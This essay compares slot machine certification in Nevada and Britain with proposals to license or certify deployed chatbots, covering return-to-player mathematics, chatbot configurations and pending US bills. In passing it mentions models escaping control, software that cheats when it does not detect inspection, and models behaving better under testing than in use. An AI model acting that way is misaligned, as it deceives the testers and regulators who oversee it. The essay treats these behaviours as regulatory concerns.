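# What gaming device certification can teach about licensing deployed language models

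## How a slot machine is certified, and what a chatbot licence would cover

Gaming device certification is how a gambling regulator checks that a slot machine, or the software behind an online game, works as its rules describe before the public may bet on it. Regulators seldom do all the technical work themselves. A private laboratory tests the game against published standards and signs a report, which the regulator relies on when approving the game for casinos or websites. Later software changes go through their own checks.

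A government that wanted to license chatbots would face a task related to certifying slot machines. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text and writes by predicting what comes next. Its answers vary from one use to the next by design. Gambling is an obvious place to look for experience, because a slot machine's results also vary by design and Nevada adopted the core of its present device rules in 1989. But a slot machine is far simpler than a chatbot, and how much of that experience applies to chatbots depends on what each consists of.

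### From random number to payout

A modern slot machine is a computer in a cabinet. The Australian Institute of Family Studies' *How electronic gambling machines work* describes how it works out a prize. When the player presses the button, the computer takes the numbers a random number generator produces at that moment and converts them to positions on a reel map, which lists the symbols on each virtual reel in order. It then looks up the resulting combination in a pay table and pays the prize listed there. For example, numbers that correspond to three kings might win five credits. The reels on the screen only display a result the software has already determined.

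The reel map allows a designer to change the odds without changing what the player sees. Harrigan and Dixon, in *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, used a freedom of information law to obtain the manufacturer's design documents for four games in use in Ontario. A physical reel usually has 22 stops, so three reels give 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 combinations. One of the games, Double Diamond Deluxe, has physical reels but also virtual reels of 72 stops in its software, which give 373,248 combinations. Another, Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, was approved in several versions that paid back between 85 and 96.2 percent of bets. The versions differed only in how often each symbol appears on the reels. At a dollar a spin, a player with ten dollars would make an average of 263 bets on the highest-paying version and 67 on the lowest-paying, and could not tell which version it was by looking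 at the machine.

The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) defines a "control program" as any software that affects the result of a wager by determining win or loss. This includes random number generation, the mapping of numbers to symbols, the evaluation of the symbols and the payment, as well as supporting functions such as accounting and the software's checks on itself. Graphics, sound and animation are excluded unless the player needs them to understand the game.

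### Return to player

The most important number in the design is the return to player (RTP), the share of all money bet that a game pays back on average over very many plays. An invented game shows the calculation. Each play costs one credit, and the generator draws a whole number from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely.

| Number drawn | Outcome | Probability | Prize in credits | Probability × prize |
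|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Jackpot | 0.002 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 3 to 177 | Small win | 0.175 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 178 to 1,000 | Nothing | 0.823 | 0 | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to 0.90. For each credit bet, the game returns 0.90 credits on average, so its RTP is 90 percent and the house keeps the other 10 percent. In general, RTP is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability, divided by the price of the bet. If the designer shrinks the range for the small win from 175 numbers to 137, the sum becomes 0.20 + 0.548 and the RTP drops to 74.8 percent, while the screen looks the same.

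An individual player learns little about the RTP from playing. In the invented game, the chance of going 100 plays without a jackpot is 0.998 to the power of 100, or about 82 percent, and those players get back about 70 percent of their money on average. Real games have much rarer outcomes. The Australian machine Dolphin Treasure has 35,640,000 possible outcomes, and the Australian Institute of Family Studies calculated that that many spins would take 5.6 years at one every five seconds, day and night. Much of gaming certification relies on the fact that anyone with the reel map and the pay table can work out the RTP exactly before any customer plays.

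### One new device in Nevada

Four parties take part. The manufacturer designs the machine, and the operator, usually a casino, offers it to players. The independent testing laboratory is a private company that the regulator has approved to test and certify games. Nevada ran its own laboratory for years before turning to private ones, according to Vegas Inc's *Two independent gaming test labs approved by the state*. The regulator in Nevada consists of two bodies. The Nevada Gaming Commission adopts the regulations, and the Nevada Gaming Control Board, which has three members and a technical staff, examines the devices.

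A manufacturer needs a licence before it can apply for any approval. Once licensed, it takes a machine with entirely new software to a laboratory for testing. *GLI-11 Gaming device submission requirements*, published by Gaming Laboratories International, one of the laboratories registered in Nevada, lists what the manufacturer must submit, including the complete source code, the percentage calculations, the reel strips and pay tables, and either a test program for the random number generator or proof of its earlier approval. The manufacturer must also explain how to change the values in the machine's memory, so that testers can set up a rare combination instead of waiting for it.

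The laboratory tests the device against the minimum standards in Regulation 14. The best known standard requires a device to pay out, in theory, "a mathematically demonstrable percentage" of the money bet (the RTP), which must be at least 75 percent. This minimum applies to each wager available on the device, so a manufacturer cannot offset a low RTP on small bets with a high one on large bets. Because the minimum applies to the theoretical RTP, a casino breaks no rule if a machine pays out less than 75 percent on a given day.

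Only chance, the player's skill or a mixture of the two may determine the outcome, and every possible outcome must be available at the start of each play. The device must display the rules, the price and the prizes accurately. It must not alter any of its functions in response to the percentage it has actually kept, so a Nevada machine must offer the same odds after a large payout as before it. This rule excludes the "compensator" that Harrigan and Dixon report from British machines, which tracked the payout ratio and influenced later wins to hold it near its target.

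The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) sets more detailed requirements. A heavily revised version of its first standard took effect in March 2026. The requirements include statistical tests of the random selection and rules on what information the machine may give the player. If the odds against an advertised top prize exceed 100 million to one, the machine must display them. It may not describe a prize as "Due" or "Overdue", because these words suggest that the prize is more likely than it really is.

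If the machine passes, the laboratory writes a report and signs a statement under penalty of perjury that, to the best of its knowledge, the product meets all of Nevada's requirements. Under Regulation 14, the report must give the version numbers and, for each relevant file, a software signature (a short code that changes if the file changes). It must also describe the configuration tested, any departures from the standard tests, and any problems found and how they were resolved. The laboratory also attests that the source code it reviewed produces materially the same software as it tested, since otherwise a manufacturer could show the laboratory one program and ship another.

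The manufacturer can now submit the device to the Nevada Gaming Control Board, which asks for a deposit of at least $13,000 and bills its review against it at $200 an hour, according to its *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026). The package contains the mathematics of every pay table, a document explaining how the device meets each standard, and a full description of the device in both technical and lay language, again under penalty of perjury. Since March 2026 it no longer has to contain the source code or copies of the software, and the manufacturer cites the laboratory's certificate by number instead of attaching it, according to the Board's *Updated Submission Standards and Forms* (2026). The Chair of the Board can still call in up to two working machines and have the staff take them apart, but ordinarily the laboratory is the only outsider that reads the code.

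The Chair may then allow or require a field test, a supervised trial with real players in a casino. Devices with a sufficient record in a jurisdiction with similar standards can skip it. A faster route for novel products, New Innovation Beta, allows a limited trial before the laboratory has certified the machine, but the machine still needs the certificate before final approval.

After its evaluation, the Board sends the manufacturer a report that explains how the device operates. The Board must not take a position in the report on whether the device should be approved. The manufacturer has 15 business days to correct or accept the report, and must then certify under penalty of perjury that, to its knowledge, the report is accurate. One ground on which the Chair may revoke an approval is that the device does not operate as the manufacturer certified, so the Chair can hold the device to the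 signed report for as long as it is in use.

The Chair of the Nevada Gaming Control Board now usually decides alone whether to approve a new device. The marked-up text in the Board's *Proposed Amendments to Nevada Gaming Commission Regulation 14* (2025) shows that, until the 2026 revision, a new device needed a recommendation from the Board and a final decision by the Commission. The Chair can still refer a case to the Board and Commission, and can attach conditions to an approval. Besides the technical standards, the Chair must consider whether approval fits the state's public policy. Under Regulation 14, approval "does not constitute certification of the device's safety". A manufacturer that learns that an approved device no longer complies must report this within three business days.

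### Britain's online games

Great Britain gives more of the work to the company that offers the game. Under the Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* (2021), an online gambling licensee chooses a test house (a testing laboratory) from an approved list and agrees the scope of the testing with it. The test house checks the mathematics, analyses the source code and plays the game. The licensee must file the report with the regulator before releasing the game. Nevada, by contrast, requires a decision by an official before a new device can be released.

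British policy on payback also differs, at least for machines in physical premises. These have no statutory minimum RTP, according to the Gambling Commission's *How can gaming machines meet their %RTP if they are random?*. Each machine must display either its RTP or the odds of winning, and customers can judge that for themselves. By contrast, machines in clubs and pubs in several Australian states must have an RTP of at least 85 percent. The regimes use the same testing method but define a fair machine differently, so a chatbot regulator could borrow their procedure but not a standard.

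### What a chatbot consists of

A chatbot's core component is its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that the developer has set by training the model on text. The model uses the weights and the conversation so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

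This choice usually involves chance, and developers call it sampling. Its main setting is the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If a token has probability *p* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. Suppose a model completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" gives Canberra a probability of 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1. At temperature 1 it names the wrong city in 30 percent of attempts. At temperature 0.5 the three probabilities are squared and rescaled to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the error rate falls to about 9 percent. At temperature 2 it rises to nearly 48 percent. The weights are the same in all three cases, much as the Lobstermania screen is the same at 85 and 96.2 percent.

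Other parts around the model also shape what a user receives. The system prompt is standing instructions that the provider gives the model before the user's first message, for instance to discuss only banking and to refuse investment advice. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that screen the user's message or the draft answer and can block it. Tools let the model search the web, run code or send an email, so an answer may depend on what a website contained at the time. Some chatbots keep a memory of earlier conversations, so two people who type the same question get answers based on different material. Finally, serving software runs the model on the provider's computers. To save money, the provider may store the weights with fewer digits, which shifts the probabilities a little, or send easy questions to a cheaper model.

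A chatbot's deployed configuration consists of its weights, system prompt, sampling settings, filters, tools, memory and serving software. Nevada wrote its definition of a control program for slot machines, but applying it by analogy helps show how much a chatbot licence might have to cover. If the test is whether a component affects the result, every component listed here passes. The exception for artistic features has no clean counterpart, because an instruction to sound warmer changes the probabilities of a chatbot's words, while a new picture on a slot machine doesn't change the odds.

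Responsibility is also divided differently for chatbots. Regulation 14 forbids a casino to alter how an approved machine operates, but a company that builds a customer service chatbot on another firm's model routinely writes its own system prompt, connects its own tools and chooses its own settings. The model's developer may never see the result. A certificate for the weights alone would not cover much of what determines the chatbot's answers. If the certificate had to cover the whole configuration, each of these businesses would need its own.

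### Licence, certificate and approval of a change

Nevada distinguishes between several legal acts that the word "licence" can cover. A licence in the strict sense allows a company to be in the business at all. Nevada processes a manufacturer's application for one in the same way as an application for a nonrestricted gaming licence, the kind that large casinos hold. The laboratory issues a certificate for a particular version of a product, and the regulator builds on that certificate when approving the device. Approval of a change covers the move from one version to the next. In Nevada, a manufacturer needs this approval in writing before it modifies a control program, except in some emergencies.

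When the Chair revokes a device's approval, the manufacturer keeps its licence. Conversely, if the Commission finds that a contractor who wrote part of a control program is unsuitable, existing devices with that contractor's code lose their approval only if the reasons for the finding also apply to the device, since a dishonest programmer may have written sound code. Britain ties device standards more closely to company licences. Its Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* bind licence holders through a condition of the licence, so a breach of the standards is a breach by the company.

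For chatbots, the same separation gives a legislature several options. It could license developers without regulating their products. It could let anyone develop a chatbot but require a certificate for each configuration offered to the public. It could approve a first version and then regulate only the changes. It could also combine these approaches.

### Three views

Supporters of version certification say every new version of a chatbot should pass independent tests against a published standard and receive approval before its public release. Sceptics reply that certification works for slot machines because their behaviour is narrow and calculable, and that no test could support the assurance that a certificate for a language model would imply. Advocates of process licensing would license the developer and its procedures for testing and release, subject to outside checks, without requiring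 separate approval for every version.

Much of the disagreement is about practical questions. One is whether an inspector could establish which configuration is running on a provider's servers at a given moment. Another is the failure rate, the share of conversations in which a model does something that a stated standard forbids. A regulator could not calculate this rate from a pay table, so it would have to estimate the rate from samples and decide how much is too much. The three camps also differ on how many updates could go out without a fresh test, and on how much of what a laboratory missed would be caught by trials with real users and monitoring after release. Another issue is that gambling laboratories are paid by the companies whose products they test. Even a perfectly reliable certificate would be of limited use if the standard did not measure the harms that people fear from chatbots.

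## The case for certifying each model version before release

The case for version certification starts with how little users know about a chatbot. Someone who asks about a medicine cannot tell from the answer how often the model answers that question dangerously, or what the provider found in its own tests. A Lobstermania player similarly cannot tell a high-paying version of the game from a low-paying one. Supporters add that the government knows little more. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. They did not ask for approval of every version,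 but version certification is one way to address their complaint.

The letter also accuses AI companies of being less than open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control. A company can have a financial reason to keep quiet. In *Demon-Haunted World*, the novelist and technology critic Doctorow (2017) describes the usual theory of cheating, in which a rational cheat compares the gain with the expected cost. Cheating pays when *G* > *pF* + *t*, where *G* is the gain, *p* the chance of being caught, *F* the punishment and *t* the technical expense of getting around the safeguards. The same calculation applies to a company hiding a known fault. Suppose a release would earn $50 million, exposure would cost $200 million, and hiding the test results costs nothing. Concealment then pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 25 percent. An outside examination raises that chance.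 A regulator that can withhold approval also removes the gain, because the company earns nothing from the model until it passes.

Lawsuits come too late to prevent some harms. A court can act only after someone has suffered an injury, noticed it and traced it to the product, while a provider can release a new version to all its users within a day. Senator Bernie Sanders has compared the possible damage from advanced AI to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). No company could pay for damage on that scale, so the threat of liability is a weak deterrent. This argument is much weaker for a customer service chatbot that misstates a refund policy, since the company can compensate the customer and correct the prompt the same day.

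Finally, a regulator that can withhold approval can make applicants supply the information it needs. A Nevada manufacturer hands over its source code because it cannot sell the device otherwise. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, works the same way. According to the text on congress.wiki, it would bar developers from deploying an advanced system until they meet their duties under the bill, which include providing details of the model's training and architecture. An evaluation programme in the Department of Energy would use the information. In its favourable analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, welcomed the "situational awareness" the government would gain.

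The bill's fine starts at $1 million for each day of violation. By Doctorow's formula, that minimum is too low. A company earning $20 million a day from a model could pay it and keep $19 million, so a court would have to impose a fine far above the minimum for the ban to deter the company much.

### From Altman's licence to Pasfield's certificate

At a Senate hearing in 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", enforce safety standards and be able to revoke licences. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, proposed at the same hearing a safety review before wide release, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. Altman's licence would cover a developer's work, like the licence a slot machine manufacturer must hold, while Marcus's review would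 cover the product itself, as a laboratory certificate does.

The difference matters when judging *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), a well-known reply to Altman by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). He oversaw more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum, and in his experience they came to protect the businesses that held them. Broadcasters were supposed to offer diversity and fairness in return for their licences, but over the years the industry got those duties weakened or removed. He expects an AI licence to shut out competitors in the same way.

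But the FCC also certifies products, and he does not object to that. Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that gave off a weak radio signal, had to meet the agency's technical criteria. Anyone could make toys, as long as the toys did not interfere with other people's radios. So his objection to licensing companies leaves much of the case for certifying products intact. His other objection, that people can download free models and run them without anyone's permission, applies to both licensing and certification.

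The most detailed proposal for certifying chatbots as products comes from Wesley Pasfield of the US Census Bureau, whose *Powering LLM Regulation through Data* (2025) would certify the application a person uses rather than the base model. Pasfield argues that regulating models by the amount of computation used to train them is like checking a drug's ingredients but not the drug itself. The company that builds the application also shapes what the user reads, and may train the model further.

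Pasfield's example is a mental health coach. A human coach may need a licence and has a known way to get one, but a company has no comparable way to show that its software is competent. Under the proposal, experts would write realistic prompts for a given use, agree on good answers, draw up a scoring guide and set a pass mark, possibly with several grades. The certifying body would publish some of the questions so that companies knew what to expect, and keep the rest hidden for the test. Experts would mark the answers at first. Later, a model could do most of the marking, with people auditing it. A company that passed could show the certificate in its advertising.

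The certificate would cover far more of the deployed configuration than a certificate for weights could. A slot machine manufacturer can read Nevada's whole standard in advance without gaining an unfair advantage, because the laboratory works out the RTP from the code and the pay table. Pasfield, however, has to hide its test questions and keep replacing them, because a developer could otherwise train its model on the answers.

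Pasfield accepts that nobody could write a test for every use of a general-purpose model and would begin with the uses that matter most to society. One product might need several certificates, for instance as a mental health coach and as a dietary coach. The proposal does not settle who would run the scheme or which updates would require a new test. Supporters of version certification need to answer the second question, because a company can change an application by editing one line of its system prompt.

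Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gave a Canadian parliamentary committee a similar starting point. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, Aguirre suggests requiring developers to state what a system is for, so that someone can assess whether it is fit for that purpose. Aguirre also argued for making tests compulsory before the methods are mature, because evaluators and certifiers have no customers until a rule requires their services. Waiting for a testing industry to appear first could therefore mean waiting indefinitely.

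### What Congress is considering

No federal law requires a company to get approval before it releases a general-purpose chatbot. President Donald Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and sets up a largely voluntary framework. According to the text quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

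The bill closest to version certification is the one Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. Its main purpose is to ban artificial superintelligence, which they define broadly as AI that matches or exceeds human ability across many domains, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, Roll Call reports, developers would have to submit their plans before building a model and get final approval before releasing it. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who evade the pauses and bans would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

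Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won the November midterm elections. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the bill as gaining support, though it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will back it. The bill would also give the new department complete access to developers' computer systems and data centres, and let it decide which systems count as advanced.

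*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes a milder proposal. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

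A Nevada slot machine stays off the casino floor until an official approves it. If the regulator only had the power to block language models, a model would go on sale unless an official objected in time. An understaffed agency would therefore delay sound models if approval were required, and let faulty ones through if it could only block them. Supporters of version certification prefer the delay, and they have a good argument when it comes to the catastrophic harms Sanders describes, but the choice is much closer for an ordinary chatbot.

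Other bills would give the government information about models without requiring its approval to release them. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to the most advanced models at least 21 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The FRONTIER Act would require a published report with each new or substantially modified frontier model and would license independent bodies to verify developers' work, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

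The voluntary approach has given supporters of formal approval another argument. In August 2026, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration was overseeing new models unpredictably and judging their national security risk by opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). If officials are going to intervene in releases anyway, developers may be better off with a published standard and a known procedure, as slot machine manufacturers have.

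### Slot machines as a precedent

Few writers have used gambling machines as a model for regulating other software, and no AI licensing proposal appears to rest on them. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci came close in a New York Times article of September 2015, written after the news that Volkswagen had used software to cheat on emissions tests. *Interrogating algorithms* (2015), a post by mathbabe, summarises her argument that the public cannot always know whether a device works properly, but regulators can inspect tamper-resistant logs of how its software runs. Regular inspections of casinos' slot machines already showed that this was practicable. Tufekci was writing about checks on devices in use, such as cars and voting machines, so requiring approval before release would go further than she did.

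Doctorow warns that software can follow the rules whenever it detects a possible inspection and cheat the rest of the time. A Las Vegas slot machine could do this by detecting its location. Gaming lawyers have also taken an interest in AI inside gambling games. An article in IMGL Magazine (2023) calls for independent testing of such AI, but focuses on the fairness of the game.

The gaming precedent is useful for chatbots mainly because it shows that a commercial software industry can survive compulsory inspection before sale. One reader of the mathbabe post predicted that companies would resist inspection by pleading trade secrets. Slot machine makers have trade secrets too, but a Nevada laboratory still reads their source code. Ontario's Alcohol and Gaming Commission also requires an independent source code review of every new control program. Under its *Gaming Device Control Programs*,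 the reviewer must follow the code from the random number generator, or the player's input, to the outcome of the game. Manufacturers still sell machines in both places, and casino gambling remains profitable.

Certification may burden AI companies more than it burdens slot machine makers. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's fees are small for a machine that may stay in casinos for years. Even so, IMGL Magazine notes that regulation has held back new technology in gaming. The public loses little if a new slot machine arrives late, but delaying a useful AI system could do more harm. Casar, who proposes a pause, also hopes that AI will produce medical breakthroughs, and Trump describes AI as a race with China that the United States must win.

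Gaming companies also have a strong reason to comply, because Nevada law treats a gaming licence as a revocable privilege in which the holder has no vested right. The privilege is valuable because the state keeps out unlicensed competitors and the odds give the house a dependable margin. A manufacturer caught shipping untested code could lose access to every casino in the state, which is worth far more than the profit on one game, so the punishment *F* in Doctorow's formula is enormous.

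No federal agency licenses American AI companies to develop or sell models, so none can take a licence away. Congress could create such a licence, and both Altman's proposal and the Sanders-Casar bill would do so in some form. Its value would depend on whether the government could keep unlicensed rivals out. Nevada can do this fairly easily, because a slot machine is a large cabinet in a building that inspectors can enter. Brookings compares unlicensed AI to pirate radio, and one station that the FCC shut down in a Brooklyn attic needed only a laptop and a cheap transmitter. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, would be even harder to suppress, because refusing it a certificate would not remove the copies already in circulation.

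The threat would be stronger against companies that sell to hospitals, banks and schools. A law could forbid these customers to use uncertified products, much as Nevada casinos may not offer unapproved machines, and a developer without certification would then lose a large market. The former FCC chairman's worry about protected incumbents would apply more strongly the more that market was worth to the companies allowed into it.

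## The case that certification does not fit language models

Approval before sale depends on conditions that slot machines happen to meet. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) sets out those conditions for medicines and asks whether the most advanced AI models meet them. It defines approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The power to refuse approval also gives the regulator influence over the tests, because the firm needs results that the regulator will accept. A rule that only requires developers to report their results gives the regulator much less influence.

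A drug regulator can identify the product, which is a molecule. It knows which companies make drugs and what most of the likely harms are, and it can see that a trial is taking place. Selling a new drug in secret is difficult, partly because insurers pay only for recognised products, and there are few enough companies to supervise. Nevada's slot machines meet these conditions more easily than medicines do, though Carpenter and Ezell do not discuss gambling. Language models may not meet them yet, but Carpenter and Ezell warn against reading their paper as an "impossibility result".

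Language models are hard to define as a product and their harms are hard to list, but these are mainly objections to approving each version. Weak enforcement, protection of incumbents and evasion would be problems for any licence, including one that covered only developers.

### What counts as one product

Nevada's definition of a control program has fixed limits, and an engineer can check what belongs to it by tracing the code. A general-purpose assistant has no single outcome to trace. The same model may draft a will and fix a payroll program, and a standard for wills would not help an evaluator judge the payroll program.

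Other companies also keep changing a model after its developer has finished with it. They may train it further on their own examples or embed it in software that lets it plan and use tools, and either change can alter the risk. A newly trained model, on the other hand, may be so similar to an existing one that it should hardly count as new. A regulator that treated every change as a new product would receive a very large number of applications, but if it treated none that way, its certificates would soon describe versions that nobody uses.

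The definition of the product also affects what a regulator can learn from experience. Carpenter and Ezell note that thousands of patients taking one drug produce evidence about one product. Suppose 500 businesses build chatbots on the same model, each with its own system prompt and tools, and a regulator receives 1,000 complaints about them. If each configuration is a separate product, the regulator has an average of two complaints about each, which is too few to show much. If it pools the complaints, it may blame the model for a fault in one company's prompt.

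Supporters of certification can reply that the regulator should certify a model for a stated use, as Pasfield and Aguirre suggest. An AI mental health coach has a narrower range of good and bad answers than a general assistant, and the business selling it is an obvious applicant. But that business may know less about testing than the model's developer and have no access to the developer's confidential information. A law could fix this by requiring the developer to supply what the certifier needs.

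General assistants that people use as counsellors, although nobody sold them as such, are harder to deal with. A provider could state a harmless use and leave its customers to find the others. The regulator would then have to look at how people use the product, which courts in Pennsylvania declined to do for a gambling machine. Licensing the developer's procedures avoids much of this trouble, since the regulator need not decide where one version ends and the next begins.

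### Harms that nobody has listed

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be even more uncertain, because some of its harms have never happened and nobody has imagined them. The risks of medicines are more familiar. Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have long known how to measure liver damage and what it leads to. A slot machine is easier still to assess, because the odds and payout of every result can be calculated from its reel map and pay table.

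A common way to test a language model is red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. It tends to find the kinds of failure that the testers have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that financial institutions underwent before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn to behave better when tested than in use. Even for a known harm, a sample of conversations can support only a limited claim about how often the model fails.

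A regulator can still certify models against the harms it can list, such as dangerous advice about medicines. Tickle Me Elmo's FCC certificate concerned only radio interference, and it was useful without covering every way a toy can hurt a child. This is a good reply for an ordinary chatbot, provided the certificate is clear about what it covers. It is much weaker for the catastrophes that Sanders fears. Approval before release is most attractive for harms that no company could pay for afterwards, and testers have the least experience with those harms.

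The tests may improve. When American drug regulation began in 1906, regulators could not keep a new medicine off the market. The law began to require review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after crises and with the help of advances in pharmacology and statistics. Carpenter and Ezell think that lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports, could similarly prepare the way for approval. They also acknowledge that the worst harm might occur before the regulator has learned enough to prevent it.

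A model could also cause harm before it is approved. A thief could copy an unreleased model's weights and use them, whereas a slot machine in the manufacturer's warehouse harms no players and a failed drug usually goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator should have to approve large training runs, or the data centres where they take place. The victims may also have no connection with the product. A patient accepts a drug's side effects in the hope of a benefit, but the target of an AI-assisted attack never chose to use the model and may live in another country. These risks are an argument for starting regulation before release, which a licence for developers could do.

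### Whether a government could run it

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues compare four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They ask whether developers have the technical means to comply with each proposal and whether a government has the people and knowledge to enforce it. They find problems with all four. A disclosure rule may require information that nobody can collect. A register may sort models by features that have little to do with risk, and auditors lack agreed criteria. A licensing standard is difficult to write without considering what the model is for.

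A licensing authority would probably face all four sets of problems. It would need disclosure to judge an application, some kind of register to know who should have applied, and audits to check that licensees keep their promises.

Guha and colleagues also warn that a rule may control the wrong thing. Their example is a chatbot that explains how to make a biological weapon. Making the weapon also requires a laboratory and raw materials, so controlling those might do more good than licensing models. They argued that chatbots added little to what was already in libraries and on Wikipedia. That claim is weak evidence now because it concerned the models of 2023, but the point about laboratories and raw materials does not depend on it.

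The goals of regulating language models can also conflict. A developer that collects less personal data protects privacy, but has less data for checking whether its model discriminates. By contrast, Nevada can require a gaming device to meet a minimum return to player and display its rules accurately, because these two requirements don't conflict.

The shortage of public staff is an easier objection to answer with the gambling precedent. Nevada bills manufacturers for its reviews and leaves most of the testing to private laboratories. But somebody still has to supervise the laboratories and the companies. Carpenter and Ezell point out that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that no comparable workforce existed for AI. Even drug regulators struggle once a product is on sale. Companies made 85 commitments to do follow-up studies of new drugs approved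 in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26. This record should worry advocates of process licensing even more than supporters of version certification, because process licensing relies more on checks after release.

### Licences and incumbents

Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman who answered Altman in the Brookings article, sees a licence primarily as a means of exclusion, since nobody without one may do the work. He would prefer standards based on a product's effects, applied to everyone who offers AI, large or small. A building code works this way when it sets how well a house must withstand an earthquake and lets the builder choose the method.

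Gambling regulators often exclude competitors on purpose. In Pennsylvania, a racetrack or stand-alone casino pays an initial fee of $50 million for its slot machine licence. Writing for the state's Supreme Court in *In re: Three Pennsylvania Skill Amusement Devices*, Justice Wecht (2026) counted ten declarations in the state's gaming law that it authorises only "limited gaming". A legislature that sees gambling as a vice has reason to keep it scarce. Few legislators want useful software to be scarce, so the high price of a casino licence is a poor model for AI.

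A certificate open to any product that passes would exclude fewer companies than a fixed number of licences, but the cost of testing would still burden small firms most. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works better in an industry with few firms, because the regulator can monitor all of them. If they are right, approval works better in the kind of market that Wheeler fears a licence would entrench.

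One advantage of version approval is that it gives the regulator leverage over even rich companies. Drug companies earn more from their newest products than from older ones, so they want to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge the next one. AI developers replace their models far more often than drug companies replace their drugs, so a regulator that approved each version would have this leverage over them without limiting how many companies could take part.

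### Skill games in Pennsylvania

A licence also makes it profitable to sell products that fall just outside the licence's definition. The Pennsylvania Skill machine, which runs software from Pace-O-Matic, a Georgia company, looks like a slot machine. The player bets between 8 cents and $4, three reels spin, and a pay table shows the prizes. The player can turn one symbol into a wild card, but chance has already determined whether the spin can win.

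After a losing spin, a prompt reading "Touch Here to Follow Me" appears for a few seconds. It leads to a memory test in which the player repeats sequences of flashing dots over 25 rounds, the last of which has 25 steps. A player who passes receives 105 percent of the bet. Wecht reports that the test takes about 12 minutes, so a player who lost $4 on every spin and passed every test would gain 20 cents each time, or about a dollar an hour. The state's lawyers told the court that the feature was there for the lawyers rather than the players.

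Under a 1983 ruling, a machine counted as a gambling device only if its results depended mainly on chance rather than skill. In 2014 a county court found the machine legal because a patient player with a good memory could in theory recover every loss, and the company and its partners used the decision to reassure customers. In 2017 the legislature extended the gaming law's definition of a slot machine to machines in which skill is the main factor.

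The machine met the gaming law's definition of a slot machine, but in 2019 the Commonwealth Court, an intermediate appeal court, decided that this law applied only to licensed machines in licensed places. In 2023 it decided that the machine was not a slot machine under the criminal law, which did apply. The trial judge in the criminal law case had refused to consider how people usually played and found it enough that a skilful player could win.

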